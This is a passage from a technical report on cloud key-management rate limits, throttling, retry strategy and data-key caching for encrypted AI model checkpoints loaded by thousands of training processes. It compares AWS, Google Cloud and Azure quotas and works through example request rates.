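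Key Vault limits transactions over ten-second periods, for each vault in each region. As of May 2026, Microsoft allows 2,000 transactions per period with a 2,048-bit RSA key in an HSM (200 a second) and 250 with a 4,096-bit key (25 a second). The limits are twice as high for software-protected keys. Transactions with both key sizes count toward one weighted total, so 248 operations with the larger key leave room for only 16 with the smaller one. Microsoft lists limits for RSA and elliptic-curve keys but not AES keys, so an operator who wraps checkpoint keys in a vault will normally use RSA, with the long-term risk described earlier.

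Spreading requests over several vaults helps only up to a point, because a subscription (Azure's billing unit) is limited to five times as many transactions as a single vault. For 2,048-bit HSM keys, the subscription limit is 10,000 transactions in ten seconds. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault throttling guidance* gives 5,000 as an example, which does not match the current limits. According to the same guidance, the limits are so low because Microsoft designed Key Vault for programs that fetch a secret once, when an administrator installs them, and not for heavy use while they run.

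Managed HSM is much faster. An instance has three partitions, each on a separate server, and Microsoft confirmed on its main documentation site in June 2026 that the service does not throttle cryptographic operations. According to a capacity guide on Microsoft's Azure China site, an instance with one partition available can unwrap about 2,200 keys a second with AES-256, 1,100 with RSA-2048 and 160 with RSA-4096. With all three partitions, it may unwrap up to three times as many. Microsoft advises customers to plan for the throughput of two partitions, or of one if they need a guaranteed rate, because maintenance and repairs sometimes take a partition out of service.

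RSA-4096 is an especially poor match for checkpoints because a checkpoint's key is wrapped once but unwrapped on every host that loads the checkpoint. The same instance can wrap 1,900 keys a second with RSA-4096, nearly as many as with AES, but unwrapping is about 12 times slower.

Microsoft measured these rates under ideal conditions, averaging over five minutes and using the same root key for every request. Requests that use many different root keys will be slower. In May 2024, Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault service limits* listed 9,000 AES-256 unwraps a second, four times today's number, and 160 for RSA-4096, the same as today. Microsoft updates its numbers after changes to the HSM firmware and recommends that customers run their own load tests.

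### The limits side by side

The table shows the limits converted to data-key unwraps per second. The quotas are defaults, and the Managed HSM rates are for one partition.

| Service and root key | Operations per second | Counting period | Above the limit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS, symmetric, three largest regions | 100,000 | 1 second | Rejected | Since July 2024 |
| AWS KMS, symmetric, six further regions | 20,000 | 1 second | Rejected | Since July 2024 |
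| AWS KMS, symmetric, elsewhere | 10,000 | 1 second | Rejected | Since July 2024 |
| AWS custom key store | 1,800 per store | 1 second | Rejected | Current, undated |
| Google Cloud KMS, software | 1,000 | 1 minute | Served if capacity allows | Since February 2026 |
| Google Cloud KMS, HSM, symmetric | 500 | 1 minute | Served if capacity allows | Since February 2026 |
| Google Cloud KMS, external | 100 | 1 second | Rejected | Since February 2026 |
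| Azure Key Vault, RSA-2048 in an HSM | 200 per vault | 10 seconds | Rejected | May 2026 |
| Azure Key Vault, RSA-4096 in an HSM | 25 per vault | 10 seconds | Rejected | May 2026 |
| Azure Managed HSM, AES-256 | 2,200 per instance | None | No throttling | Current, undated |
| Azure Managed HSM, RSA-4096 | 160 per instance | None | No throttling | Current, undated |

AWS caps requests at 100,000, whereas Google may answer more than 500 but doesn't guarantee it, so these figures don't show that AWS's service is 200 times as fast as Google's.

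### What a throttled host receives

When a host exceeds its request limit on AWS, it gets a `ThrottlingException` with the message "You have exceeded the rate at which you may call KMS." The HTTP status code is 400, which web services normally use for a malformed request, so a custom loader that treats every 400 as a permanent failure would give up on a checkpoint it could have opened a second later. AWS recommends retrying with a longer wait after each failure, and some of its software libraries do this automatically. If a CloudHSM cluster has no free sessions, the host gets a `KMSInternalException` and should retry then too.

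AWS can also throttle a customer who is within quota but repeatedly changes the state of one key, for example by enabling and disabling it. AWS calls this a "hot key". Ordinary Decrypt calls don't change a key's state, so many hosts can unwrap data keys under the same root key without triggering this throttling.

Google Cloud returns a `RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED` error with status code 429 (too many requests). Google Cloud's *Monitor and adjust Cloud KMS quotas* explains that under soft enforcement, this happens only when the project is over its quota and the system cannot serve the request. Azure Key Vault also returns 429. Microsoft's throttling guidance states in one place that rejected requests do not count toward the quota and in another that all requests do. The safe assumption is that they count, which makes immediate retries a bad idea.

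A Managed HSM instance does not return throttling errors. When its hardware is overloaded, the hosts will presumably get slow responses and timeouts, which are harder to diagnose than a clear error code.

### Who is charged, and how other workloads interfere

AWS counts each request against the account that makes it, even if another account owns the key. If a company keeps its root keys in one central account and runs its training jobs in others, each training account has its own quota and the central account is not a bottleneck. Google Cloud counts requests against the project that contains the key, so ten teams using keys from one central project share its quota in each region.

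AWS's quota covers every user and program in the account, as well as AWS services that call KMS for them. When someone downloads files encrypted under a KMS key from S3, the Decrypt requests that S3 makes count against the customer's quota. For example, a data team and a training job might share an account in a region with a quota of 10,000 requests a second. If the team runs a program that reads 9,800 encrypted 1 KB files a second, and each file needs its own Decrypt call, the program reads less than 10 MB of data a second but leaves only 200 calls a second for all the training hosts. Some hosts will then wait for a 32-byte key while the network and storage system are nearly idle.

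Google's services have been able to interfere in the same way since February 2026. Before then, a database's requests to use a customer's software-protected key did not count towards any KMS quota. Now they do, although enforcement is soft.

The remedy differs between providers. On AWS, the training job should have its own account, but the root key can stay where it is. On Google Cloud, the root key should have its own project, and moving the job to another project does not help. On Azure, the checkpoint keys should have their own vault, preferably in a subscription with little other key traffic.

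AWS's custom key stores are an exception to the first of these rules. The limit of 1,800 covers all the accounts that use a store, so protection comes from using a separate store rather than a separate account. Google's external keys are the most exposed, with a hard limit of 100 operations a second for the whole project. A single faulty program with permission to use any one of the project's external keys could exhaust that limit and stop every training host from loading its checkpoint.

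## What happens when thousands of nodes load a checkpoint at once

Whether a restart reaches these limits depends partly on which system decrypts the checkpoint. If the training hosts decrypt it, the number of KMS requests depends on how many processes read the checkpoint and how many keys each one needs. If a storage service decrypts it, the number can also grow with the checkpoint's size.

### Calculating the request rate

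For client-side encryption, the average request rate is

$$\text{KMS calls per second} = \frac{\text{readers} \times \text{distinct wrapped keys per reader}}{\text{loading time}}$$

A reader is any process that unwraps its own keys. It needs to unwrap each distinct key only once, because it can keep the unwrapped key until it has finished loading.

If the storage service calls the KMS on every request, the rate is

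$$\text{KMS calls per second} = \frac{\text{storage requests}}{\text{loading time}} = \frac{\text{bytes read} \div \text{bytes per request}}{\text{loading time}}$$

These are averages over the whole load. A loader that requests all its keys before reading any data sends all its KMS calls in a burst at the start. For a burst, dividing the number of calls by the KMS limit is more useful, because it gives the shortest time in which the KMS can answer them all.

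### One key per process

Training software normally runs a separate process for each accelerator, and the eight processes on a node do not automatically share the keys they unwrap. If one data key protects the whole checkpoint, the example cluster therefore makes 4,000 calls per restart, rather than the earlier figure of 500, which assumed one request per host. AWS describes the same problem within a single program, where threads that find a cache empty at the same moment each send their own Decrypt call.

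That is a small number of requests for most key services. An AWS custom key store, limited to 1,800 operations a second, takes about 2.2 seconds to handle them. AWS's standard service takes 0.04 seconds in its largest regions.

### Fifty keys per process

Many checkpoints have far more files than the cluster has accelerators, and an encryption library may request a new data key for each file. If each of 4,000 processes has to unwrap 50 keys, the cluster makes 200,000 calls, which take about 111 seconds at 1,800 calls per second.

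The 50 is an assumption, but a moderate one. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (Gossman, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) studied a model with only 3 billion parameters on four GPUs, where each checkpoint had 132 files, or 33 per process. The paper also tested TorchSnapshot, a checkpointing library that by default cuts large objects into 512 MB pieces and writes each to its own file. At that size, the 31 GB each process reads in the example cluster would make about 60 files.

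The table gives the minimum time for both cases at some of the limits described earlier.

| Root key and calls per second | One key per process | 50 keys per process |
|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS, three largest regions: 100,000 | 0.04 seconds | 2 seconds |
| AWS KMS, smaller regions: 10,000 | 0.4 seconds | 20 seconds |
| AWS custom key store: 1,800 | 2.2 seconds | 111 seconds |
| Google Cloud KMS, HSM: 500 | 8 seconds | 6.7 minutes |
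| Azure Key Vault, RSA-2048 in an HSM: 200 | 20 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Google Cloud KMS, external: 100 | 40 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Azure Key Vault, RSA-4096 in an HSM: 25 | 2.7 minutes | 2.2 hours |

The Google HSM row is pessimistic, because Google's per-minute counting and soft enforcement leave room for faster bursts.

Nearly all of the 200,000 calls are duplicates. The 32 accelerators that hold one copy of the model need 32 × 50 = 1,600 different keys in total, and the KMS unwraps each key 125 times, once for every copy of the model.

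The timing of the calls matters as much as their number. Gossman and colleagues found that all the checkpointing software they examined restores processes in parallel but loads each process's files one at a time, with each file fully in place before the next starts. If the loader also requests each file's key only when it reaches that file, the 200,000 calls spread over the whole load. Over 12 minutes they average 278 a second, well within the limit of 1,800. They may still arrive in waves, because processes that start together and read files of similar size tend to reach the next file together. A wave of 4,000 calls in one second would exceed the limit.

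### When S3 decrypts the checkpoint

With server-side encryption, S3 makes the KMS calls, still at the expense of the customer's quota.

AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* states that, without a Bucket Key (a setting that lets S3 reuse a short-lived key), S3 calls the KMS on every request for a KMS-encrypted object. AWS explains that S3 discards the readable key after each use, so it has none left for the next request.

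Programs usually split the download of a large object into several requests. AWS's *Performance guidelines for Amazon S3* recommends fetching different byte ranges of the object over parallel connections. Each fetch is an ordinary download request with an extra header that specifies the range. AWS's statement about KMS calls covers every request, though it does not mention ranges, so each range should cause one call. An operator can check this by downloading one object in ten ranges and counting the Decrypt entries in the KMS log.

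AWS's *最佳實務設計模式*, the Chinese edition of a white paper on S3 performance, gives 8 MB or 16 MB as typical range sizes. *Object Storage*, a guide from the cloud provider OVHcloud, gives the same sizes. AWS's current guidelines recommend matching the part size of the original upload and don't name a typical size.

To load 125 TB in two minutes with 16 MB ranges, the example cluster needs

$$\frac{125 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes}}{16 \times 10^{6} \text{ bytes} \times 120 \text{ seconds}} \approx 65{,}000 \text{ KMS calls per second}$$

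With 8 MB ranges, the rate is about 130,000 calls a second, which exceeds AWS's largest default quota. The totals are 7.8 million and 15.6 million calls. At 10,000 calls a second, the quota in many smaller regions, the 7.8 million calls would take 13 minutes. If the root key were in a custom key store, they would take 72 minutes.

Much of this load comes from the two-minute target. If loading takes 10 to 15 minutes, which AWS considers typical for a cluster of this size, the rate with 16 MB ranges falls to between 8,700 and 13,000 calls a second. That is well under the quota in Oregon but near or over it in Stockholm. Spreading the optimizer state across the copies reduces the data the cluster reads from 125 TB to about 26 TB, which cuts the number of calls by almost four-fifths.

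Larger ranges also help, because doubling the range size halves the number of KMS calls. To stay within 10,000 calls a second and still finish in two minutes, the loader would need ranges of at least 104 MB. A loader that read the 125 TB in 440 KB pieces would cause 284 million KMS calls, which would take 47 minutes even at 100,000 a second.

S3 also limits request rates. AWS's *Performance design patterns for Amazon S3* advises customers to spread their traffic once they exceed 5,500 read requests a second for one prefix, the opening part of an object's name. At 65,000 requests a second, the checkpoint would need at least 12 prefixes. S3 adds capacity gradually as traffic grows, and meanwhile rejects some requests with a 503 "Slow Down" response. AWS also recommends increasing traffic gradually, which is difficult for a cluster that goes from no reads to millions within seconds.

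AWS also recommends retrying the slowest 1% of downloads when all requests are the same size, or the slowest 5% when they are large and vary in size. This is sensible for storage, but if every request causes a KMS call, every retry does too. Retrying 1% of the 16 MB ranges adds 78,000 calls.

### How long a key request takes

The time for one Decrypt call is the sum of the network round trip, the work inside the KMS and any time spent in a queue. A process's first call must also set up an encrypted connection, which takes more round trips. AWS recommends reusing connections to S3 to avoid this delay, and the same applies to a KMS.

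Suppose, for illustration, that each KMS call takes 10 milliseconds. A process that unwraps 50 keys one after another waits half a second. If it sends ten calls at a time, it waits 50 milliseconds. If each call takes 250 milliseconds, the limit for an external key manager, those waits become 12.5 seconds and 1.25 seconds. These delays are small compared with a load of several minutes, provided the KMS accepts the calls.

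Thousands of processes loading a checkpoint at once may exceed the key service's request quota, even if each sends only one call at a time. At 10 milliseconds a call, one process can make 100 calls a second, so 4,000 processes can make 400,000, four times AWS's largest default quota. Sending each process's calls in parallel raises the rate further. This saves time while the total stays below the quota, but above it the extra calls mostly produce rejections.

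With server-side encryption, a KMS call delays every range read. Each process in the example cluster reads about 1,950 ranges of 16 MB. At 10 milliseconds each, the KMS calls add 20 seconds if the process fetches one range at a time, but only 0.6 seconds if it fetches 32 at once.

An operator should time several thousand calls from the training network and record both the median and the slowest times, because the slowest matter more in a restart.

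### Retries

Processes usually retry with exponential backoff, doubling the wait after each failure. This works badly when thousands of them fail at the same moment and then wait the same length of time.

In the one-key case with a limit of 1,800 calls a second, all 4,000 calls arrive in the first second, and the KMS accepts 1,800 and rejects 2,200. The rejected processes wait one second and retry together, and the KMS rejects 400 of them. Those wait two seconds and succeed. The last process gets its key about three seconds after the start instead of 2.2, a difference that hardly matters.

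With 50 keys per process, the same method fails. Suppose the processes send all 200,000 calls at once and the wait between attempts doubles from one second to a maximum of 20 seconds. The KMS answers 1,800 calls in each round, so it needs 112 rounds and is idle between them. Fetching the keys takes 36 minutes, although the quota would have allowed it in under two. If clients gave up on a call after five attempts, they would never receive 191,000 of the 200,000 keys.

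Jitter solves most of this by making each rejected call wait a random time before retrying. With waits of up to 20 seconds, the retries arrive continuously and the KMS can serve its full quota of requests in nearly every second. By the same rough calculation, the cluster then has all its keys in about two minutes.

Jitter can also prevent the initial burst. If each of the 4,000 processes waits a random time of up to three seconds before requesting its one key, the calls average 1,333 a second and the KMS rejects few or none of them. This adds at most about three seconds to a load that takes minutes.

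### Why the slowest process sets the restart time

Training cannot resume until every process has its part of the model, because the copies of the model train in step. The loading software may impose the same wait. *Orbax* (Gaffney, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's checkpointing library for the JAX machine-learning framework, in which no process can finish loading until all the pieces of every array are in place.

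A rare delay therefore becomes a common one. If each key request has a probability p of being slow, and the requests are independent, then the chance that at least one of n requests is slow is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose one call in 1,000 takes two seconds. On a single node with eight processes, fewer than 1% of restarts include such a call, but with 4,000 processes, 98% do. The median call is still fast, and a test on one node will almost always look fine. In practice, slow calls tend to occur together, for instance when a network link is congested, so fewer restarts are affected than these percentages, which assume independent calls, but the bad restarts are worse.

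### Measured loading times

The best field data on restarts come from Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a production cluster with 504 GPUs in 63 nodes. Sixty of the nodes trained a model with 102 billion parameters, almost the same size as the example model. Lablup, which supplied the cluster's management software, measured 20 restarts. The mean loading time was 33 minutes and the median was 31.

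The storage system delivered an average of 151 GB a second during those 33 minutes, only 21.5% of its maximum read bandwidth. Each read request took 78 milliseconds and spent 57% of that time in a queue before the storage system answered. Throughput dropped towards the end of all 20 loads, without a matching rise in queueing. Lablup considers this consistent with most of the cluster waiting for a few processes to finish.

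Lablup's figure of 33 minutes includes reading training data as well as loading the checkpoint. At the average rate, the cluster would have read almost 300 TB in that time, but its six copies of a 1.3 TB checkpoint total about 8 TB. The rest must be training data, repeated reads or both, so 33 minutes overestimates the time needed to load a checkpoint alone.

Lablup did not study key requests. If each of the 480 training GPUs ran one process that requested 50 keys, they would make 24,000 calls. At 1,800 calls a second, these would take 13 seconds, or 0.7% of the average load time.

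An earlier problem on the same cluster better illustrates the risk. Tests on two to four nodes had shown no major issue, but start-up on 60 nodes took more than eight hours. The software was meant to read large continuous blocks, but the storage system received so many small random reads that they overwhelmed the service that looks up where each file is stored, even though each node's traffic looked unremarkable on its own. After the teams split the data into separate files for each process and tuned the storage, start-up took less than eight minutes. Key requests could fail in the same way, since they are tiny and only their number causes trouble.

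Gaffney and colleagues measured how much duplicate reads slow loading. They loaded a 70-billion-parameter Llama model onto groups of 64 machines, each group holding one complete copy. Loading took 28 seconds with two copies and 231 seconds with 32, even though each machine read the same amount of data. When one group read the checkpoint and passed it to the others over the network, the 32 copies were ready in 47 seconds. The machines had no accelerators and slower network connections than real training hosts, so the exact times will not apply to those hosts, but the comparison between the two methods probably will.

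They also point out that the number of storage requests can become a bottleneck, even when the requests carry little data. For example, listing the files in a folder can become intolerably slow when thousands of machines do it at once. Requests for keys would have been a small part of their slowest load, which took 231 seconds. If each of the 2,048 machines had unwrapped one key, at a combined rate of 500 calls a second, the calls would have taken about four seconds.

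Storage and networking problems also dominated on a cluster about as large as the example. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes training a Swiss model called Apertus on up to 4,096 GPUs. Thousands of processes reading the same files overloaded the storage servers that held them, and spreading each file over more servers relieved the problem. Mismatched versions of two communication libraries made restarts from checkpoints slow or unreliable. Loading the software image on each node took negligible time on a small job but significant time on a large one.

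### The cost of decryption itself

After a host gets the key to an encrypted checkpoint, it still has to decrypt the data. The available measurements suggest that decryption can take longer than the key requests.

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an encrypted version of Safetensors, a common file format for model weights. Loading a 32-billion-parameter model into vLLM, a program for running language models, took 7.6 seconds from plain files and 112 seconds from encrypted ones. With Transformers, another library, loading took 21 seconds from plain files and 108 seconds from encrypted ones.

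The encryption algorithm accounts for little of the difference. Zhu and colleagues timed the steps of loading one 300 MB tensor, a block of weights, which took 0.41 seconds. Copying the encrypted data took 45% of that time, converting the result into a Python object took 41%, and decryption took only 13.5%, a speed of more than 5 GB a second. They describe the program as a proof of concept and plan to remove the extra copies.

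The fifteenfold slowdown in vLLM is also a poor guide to a real restart. The test server stored the models on an ordinary hard disk, which cannot read some 65 GB in 7.6 seconds, so the files were almost certainly already in memory. A training host that fetches its checkpoint over a busy network waits much longer for data and can decrypt some of it while it waits.

The encrypted vLLM load ran at 0.6 GB a second. At that speed, a process in the example cluster would need about 53 seconds to load its 31 GB, assuming that the eight processes on a node did not slow each other down. Decryption alone, without the copying and conversion, would take about six seconds. Both times are longer than the 2.2 seconds that a custom key store needs to handle 4,000 one-key requests, so an operator with few keys will gain more from better loading code than from a higher KMS quota.

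CryptoTensors also shows how a file can have many keys without many KMS calls. The 32-billion-parameter model has 707 tensors, each with its own data key, but one master key wraps them all. The loader requests only the master key and unwraps the rest itself. If 4,000 processes each sent 707 calls to the KMS instead, a custom key store would need 26 minutes to answer them. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long a remote key service takes to return the master key.

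### When key requests matter

For client-side encryption, an operator can estimate the point at which key requests would take as long as the load itself:

$$\text{keys per process} = \frac{\text{KMS limit} \times \text{loading time}}{\text{number of processes}}$$

For the 4,000 processes of the example cluster, this gives:

| KMS calls per second | Load of 2 minutes | Load of 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
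| 100,000 | 3,000 keys | 15,000 keys |
| 10,000 | 300 keys | 1,500 keys |
| 1,800 | 54 keys | 270 keys |
| 500 | 15 keys | 75 keys |
| 100 | 3 keys | 15 keys |

With one key per process, storage is the main bottleneck in every row. With 50 keys per process, an AWS customer using the standard service can still mostly ignore the KMS, but one whose root key is in a custom store has almost no margin on a two-minute load. A customer using Google's external keys would wait longer for keys than for data even on a ten-minute load.

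Faster loading can raise the rate of key requests. If a team cuts its loading time from ten minutes to two but makes the same number of KMS calls, its average request rate rises fivefold and may exceed a KMS limit that it had not reached with slower storage.

With server-side encryption but no Bucket Keys, the number of KMS calls grows with the number of storage requests. On the example cluster, these calls can exceed the quota at ordinary range sizes, and changing the range size or the retry settings also changes the KMS load.

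In all these cases, a failed request can delay a job much more than a slow one. If one process out of 4,000 runs out of retries and exits, the whole job usually has to restart. On Lablup's cluster, the automatic restart came a median of 11 minutes after a failure, and the new load took about half an hour. One missing 32-byte key would have delayed training on 480 GPUs by over 40 minutes, whereas a few more retries might have taken seconds. A loader should therefore keep retrying a throttled key request for several minutes before it gives up.

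## Client-side data-key caching

A data-key cache keeps an unwrapped key in a program's memory so that the program can reuse it without calling the KMS again. AWS (2017) added one to its Encryption SDK in August 2017 and recommended it particularly to customers who still hit their KMS limit after AWS had raised it. The cache is inside the program that encrypts or decrypts the data, so it helps only with client-side encryption. With server-side encryption, the training host never has a data key to cache.

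### How a lookup works

Suppose a training process opens an encrypted shard. The file's header contains the wrapped key and the encryption context, and the process needs the unwrapped key. AWS's *Data key caching details* sets out the steps for encryption, and decryption follows the same order:

1. The SDK reads the header and asks its caching component for the key.
2. The caching component searches the cache for a matching entry.
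3. If an entry matches and is within its limits, the SDK uses that key and makes no KMS call. This is a hit.
4. If an entry matches but has passed a limit, the caching component evicts it and carries on as if nothing had matched.
5. If nothing matches, which is a miss, the caching component has the KMS unwrap the key, saves the result in the cache and returns it.

According to the SDK's developer guide (AWS, 2024), a decryption entry matches only if it has the same algorithm suite (the set of cryptographic methods the file uses), encryption context, partition name and wrapped key. An encryption lookup doesn't use the wrapped key, because any data key with the right properties works.

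The context has to be on that list because requests answered from the cache never reach the KMS. In the earlier example, a contractor copied the "frontier" checkpoint into the "demo" folder, and the KMS refused to unwrap its key because the labels did not match. A home-made cache in the loading service might look up keys by the wrapped key alone. If the service had recently loaded the frontier model for someone else, it would then find the key in memory and decrypt the contractor's copy.

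The partition name separates caching components that use the same cache. Each component gets a random partition name by default, so it can use only its own entries. A programmer can give two components the same name so that they share entries, but AWS's *Class CachingCryptoMaterialsManager* warns that this can accidentally bypass access controls if the components have different key settings.

The cache also has a capacity and evicts the least recently used entry when full. AWS's *Caching APIs*, the reference for the C version, notes that encryption and decryption entries share this capacity. The JavaScript version also checks for expired entries in the background, one entry a minute by default. At that rate, checking 100 entries takes 100 minutes, so an expired key that nobody requests may stay in memory long after the SDK would no longer use it.

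### Reusing a key to encrypt, remembering a key to decrypt

People use "data-key caching" for two practices with quite different consequences.

The SDK normally requests a new data key for every file it encrypts. With an encryption cache, it requests one data key and encrypts several files under it, so their headers all contain the same wrapped key. Anyone who obtains that data key can decrypt all of those files for as long as copies exist, and an operator who later wants separate data keys has to re-encrypt the files. The SDK caches data keys only for algorithm suites that derive a separate encryption key for each file, so repeated IVs are not a problem.

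A decryption cache keeps data keys that the program has already unwrapped so it can reuse them. It does not change the stored files.

The SDK stores the two kinds of entry separately, so a process that saves a shard and immediately reads it back to check it will call the KMS, even though the key is already in memory.

A decryption cache helps a reader that opens each file once only if the writer used the same data key for several files. In AWS's *Data key caching example*, 500 producers each encrypt one record a second, and two consumers decrypt them. Without caching, the producers make 500 KMS calls a second in each region and the consumers make 1,000. If each producer uses a key for 100 records, those numbers fall to 5 and 10. If the producers used a new key for every record, caching would not reduce the consumers' KMS calls.

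Each consumer also needs a large enough cache. AWS's *Data key caching example code* gives each consumer a cache of 100 entries, which is too small for 500 producers. If the producers' records arrive in turn, the cache evicts each key before that producer's next record arrives. The cache would need to hold at least 500 keys to get close to the 1% in AWS's example.

The encryption context determines whether a checkpoint writer can reuse a data key. If the context contains only the run and step, all the files that one process writes in one save can share a key. If the program uses each file's path as the context, as AWS and Google suggest, no two files have the same context, so the encryption cache never gets a hit.

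### Limits on age, messages and bytes

AWS's *Setting cache security thresholds* describes three limits on each cached key. According to comments in AWS's sample code, two of them apply only to encryption, so a program that only decrypts needs to set only the maximum age.

| Limit | Allowed values | Default | Applies to decryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum age | Above 0, with no upper bound | None, the programmer must choose | Yes |
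| Messages encrypted | 1 to 2^32 | 2^32 | No |
| Bytes encrypted | 0 to 2^63 − 1 | 2^63 − 1 | No |

A message is one encryption operation, usually on one file. The default limits on messages and bytes are too high to affect checkpoints. The limit of 2^63 bytes is enough for about 9.2 million copies of the 1 TB example checkpoint. A programmer who sets only the maximum age therefore allows effectively unlimited reuse of a data key until it expires.

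The SDK counts the file it is about to encrypt towards the byte limit. AWS's launch post gives the example of a security policy that allows no more than 10 GB under one key. A 31 GB shard exceeds this by itself, but the SDK still encrypts it whole because the first use of a key is exempt from the limits. The shard gets a new key that no other file will share. To comply with such a policy, an operator has to cut the shard into smaller files. With files of 512 MB, about 19 fit under each key, and a process with 60 files needs four keys.

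The SDK bypasses the cache for data of unknown size, such as a stream, because it cannot check in advance whether the total will exceed the byte limit. It requests a new key instead. The programmer can avoid this by declaring the size before streaming the data. In the JavaScript version, declaring too small a size causes an error.

A checkpoint writer can always declare the data size, because tensor sizes are fixed before writing starts. If it streams the data without declaring a size, it bypasses the cache and gets a new key for every file. There is no error message, so the operator may notice only when the next restart makes 50 times as many KMS calls as expected. AWS describes this bypass only for encryption, which makes sense because the byte limit does not apply to decryption.

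The age limit matters most when loading a checkpoint. The SDK checks the limit at each cache lookup, so a process that has already opened a 31 GB file can finish decrypting it after the cache entry expires. The next file the process opens after that causes a cache miss.

Suppose each of the 4,000 processes reads 50 files one after another in 12 minutes, all under the same data key, so that it opens a file every 14.4 seconds. With a maximum age of one minute, every fifth file causes a miss, so each process makes ten KMS calls and the cluster makes 40,000. With a maximum age of ten minutes, the value in AWS's sample consumer, each process makes two calls and the cluster makes 8,000. A maximum age longer than the whole load reduces the total to 4,000.

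The extra calls also tend to arrive in bursts. The processes start together, so their cache entries expire at nearly the same time, and each round of expiries can trigger up to 4,000 simultaneous calls to the KMS. Varying the maximum age slightly between processes would spread the calls out.

AWS recommends the shortest maximum age for cached keys that still gives the benefit of caching. Its launch post gives an example of traffic that, like checkpoint saves, comes in bursts. Each burst lasts five seconds and they arrive once a minute, so a maximum age of 20 seconds prevents any key from lasting until the next burst. If a run saves every hour and each save takes a few minutes, a ten-minute maximum age would likewise give each checkpoint its own keys. Including the step number in the encryption context does this more reliably, because no two checkpoints then share a context.

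### Which SDK versions still have the cache

AWS has been moving away from this cache. Newer versions of the SDK connect to a KMS through keyrings, which replace master key providers. In some languages, the cache works only with those providers.

| Language and version | Data-key cache |
|---|---|
| C 2.x, JavaScript 4.x | Available, works with keyrings |
| Java 2.x | Available |
| Java 3.x | Deprecated, works only with master key providers |
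| Python 4.x | Available with master key providers, which are now legacy |
| .NET 4.x | Not available |
| Rust 1.x, Go 0.1.x | AWS documents no way to create one |

AWS's *Data key caching* (2026) documents the Java restriction, and AWS's how-to page documents the gap in .NET support. The sample code page is out of date and still describes the feature as available in every supported language.

Python matters most here because much training code uses it. In its Python documentation, AWS advises against using the legacy components, which include the data-key cache. It offers the hierarchical keyring, which caches an intermediate key, as the alternative.

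The Python cache also had a security flaw in 2026. *CVE 2026 6550*, an entry in the security company Mondoo's vulnerability database, describes how a local user with some access could exploit a shared cache to bypass the SDK's key-commitment policy. Key commitment guarantees that an encrypted file decrypts successfully under only one key. Without it, an attacker can construct a file that decrypts to different contents under two keys, so two groups of hosts could load different weights from the same file without any check failing. AWS fixed the flaw in versions 3.3.1 and 4.0.5. The flaw is fairly difficult to exploit, but it is a good reason not to share a cache between components unnecessarily.

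### When many threads miss at once

A cache in a busy program can fail when an entry expires. If 100 threads are using the same key when it reaches its maximum age, each thread finds no valid entry and calls the KMS separately, which is known as a cache stampede. *Caching KMS data keys in multi-thread environments*, a post on AWS's security blog, describes this problem in the SDK's own cache, which cannot make threads wait for a request that another thread has already sent.

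The damage is temporary for decryption, because the KMS unwraps the same key 100 times and returns the same 32 bytes each time. It lasts much longer for encryption, because the KMS generates 100 different keys, the threads write files under all of them, and every reader then has to unwrap 100 keys.

This would make a checkpoint slower to load. Suppose each of the 32 processes that save it uses eight threads, and all eight find the cache empty. The processes then create 256 keys instead of 32. Those 256 calls hardly matter, but when the cluster loads the checkpoint, each of its 4,000 processes has to unwrap eight keys instead of one. Each load then needs 32,000 calls instead of 4,000, which take 18 seconds instead of 2.2 in an AWS custom key store.

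To avoid duplicate KMS calls, the first thread to miss the cache records that a request is under way and calls the KMS. Other threads that need the same key wait for the result. A slow call delays all of them, so the cache also needs a timeout after which another thread may try. In one of the caches that AWS supplies with the hierarchical keyring, the default timeout is ten seconds.

A cache can also avoid most of the waiting by refreshing an entry before it expires. In AWS's default cache for the hierarchical keyring, one thread calls the KMS ten seconds before the expiry while the others keep using the existing entry. AWS's MultiThreaded cache is also safe for use by many threads but lacks this feature, so many threads can call the KMS at once when an entry expires.

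Refreshing an encryption entry produces a new data key, but refreshing a decryption entry returns the same key, so it adds only a new permission check and another entry in the KMS log. Neither refresh helps on a cold start, when the cache is empty.

### The NICE Actimize case

AWS's account of stampedes is about NICE Actimize, which makes software to detect financial crime. Its platform processes millions of encrypted messages a day for hundreds of client companies and keeps each client's data under separate keys. Hundreds of parallel threads were using the SDK's cache.

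Stampedes had created so many data keys that the company's database tables contained 30 unique keys for every 100 records. A program that read every record once would have needed to call the KMS for at least 30% of them, however good its cache was.

NICE Actimize put its own cache between the SDK and the KMS. The cache has two parts, one for newly generated data keys and one for unwrapped ones. When a key is missing, a single thread fetches it while the others wait. By default, one thread refreshes each entry after an hour while the others keep using the old value. The company decided against the hierarchical keyring because it requires a database, which the company would have had to secure and keep running for encryption to work.

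The customer's KMS costs fell by 77%. AWS does not give the number of calls before and after, and the result includes the effect of a key-rotation policy that AWS mentions but doesn't describe. KMS bills also include a fixed monthly charge for each root key, so the number of calls may have fallen by more than the cost. The account comes from AWS, the vendor, with help from the customer's head of architecture, but a large saving is plausible when nearly a third of the records have their own key.

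Data-key caching is unlikely to bring the same saving on a training cluster. NICE Actimize's programs run continuously and use the same clients' keys repeatedly, so after the first few seconds most lookups can be hits. A process that loads a checkpoint starts with an empty cache, may need each key only once, and then trains for hours without needing any. NICE Actimize's duplicate requests also came from threads inside one program, which can easily share memory, whereas a cluster's come from separate processes on separate machines. The lesson about writing still applies, because generating unnecessary keys during a save adds key requests to every later load.

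### Cold restarts

After a full restart, each of the example cluster's 4,000 new processes has an empty cache. If the checkpoint has one data key and each process reads one file, every process misses once and the KMS receives 4,000 calls, as many as without caching.

One cache per host would cut the number of calls from 4,000 to 500. The SDK does not provide one, because its local cache belongs to a single process. The operator could run a small service on each host that fetches keys and passes them to the training processes, or have one process per host fetch the key and share it through memory. Writing the key to a local file would be easiest, but AWS warns programmers never to store plaintext data keys on disk. The host cache must also combine simultaneous requests for the same key into one call. Otherwise the eight processes on each host, which start together, would each make a call,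 and the total would be 4,000 again.

With 50 files per process, the result depends on how the writer assigned keys. The table assumes that a loader without a cache calls the KMS for every file it opens, that keys stay cached until the load finishes, and that the cluster splits the model across processes the same way for saving and loading.

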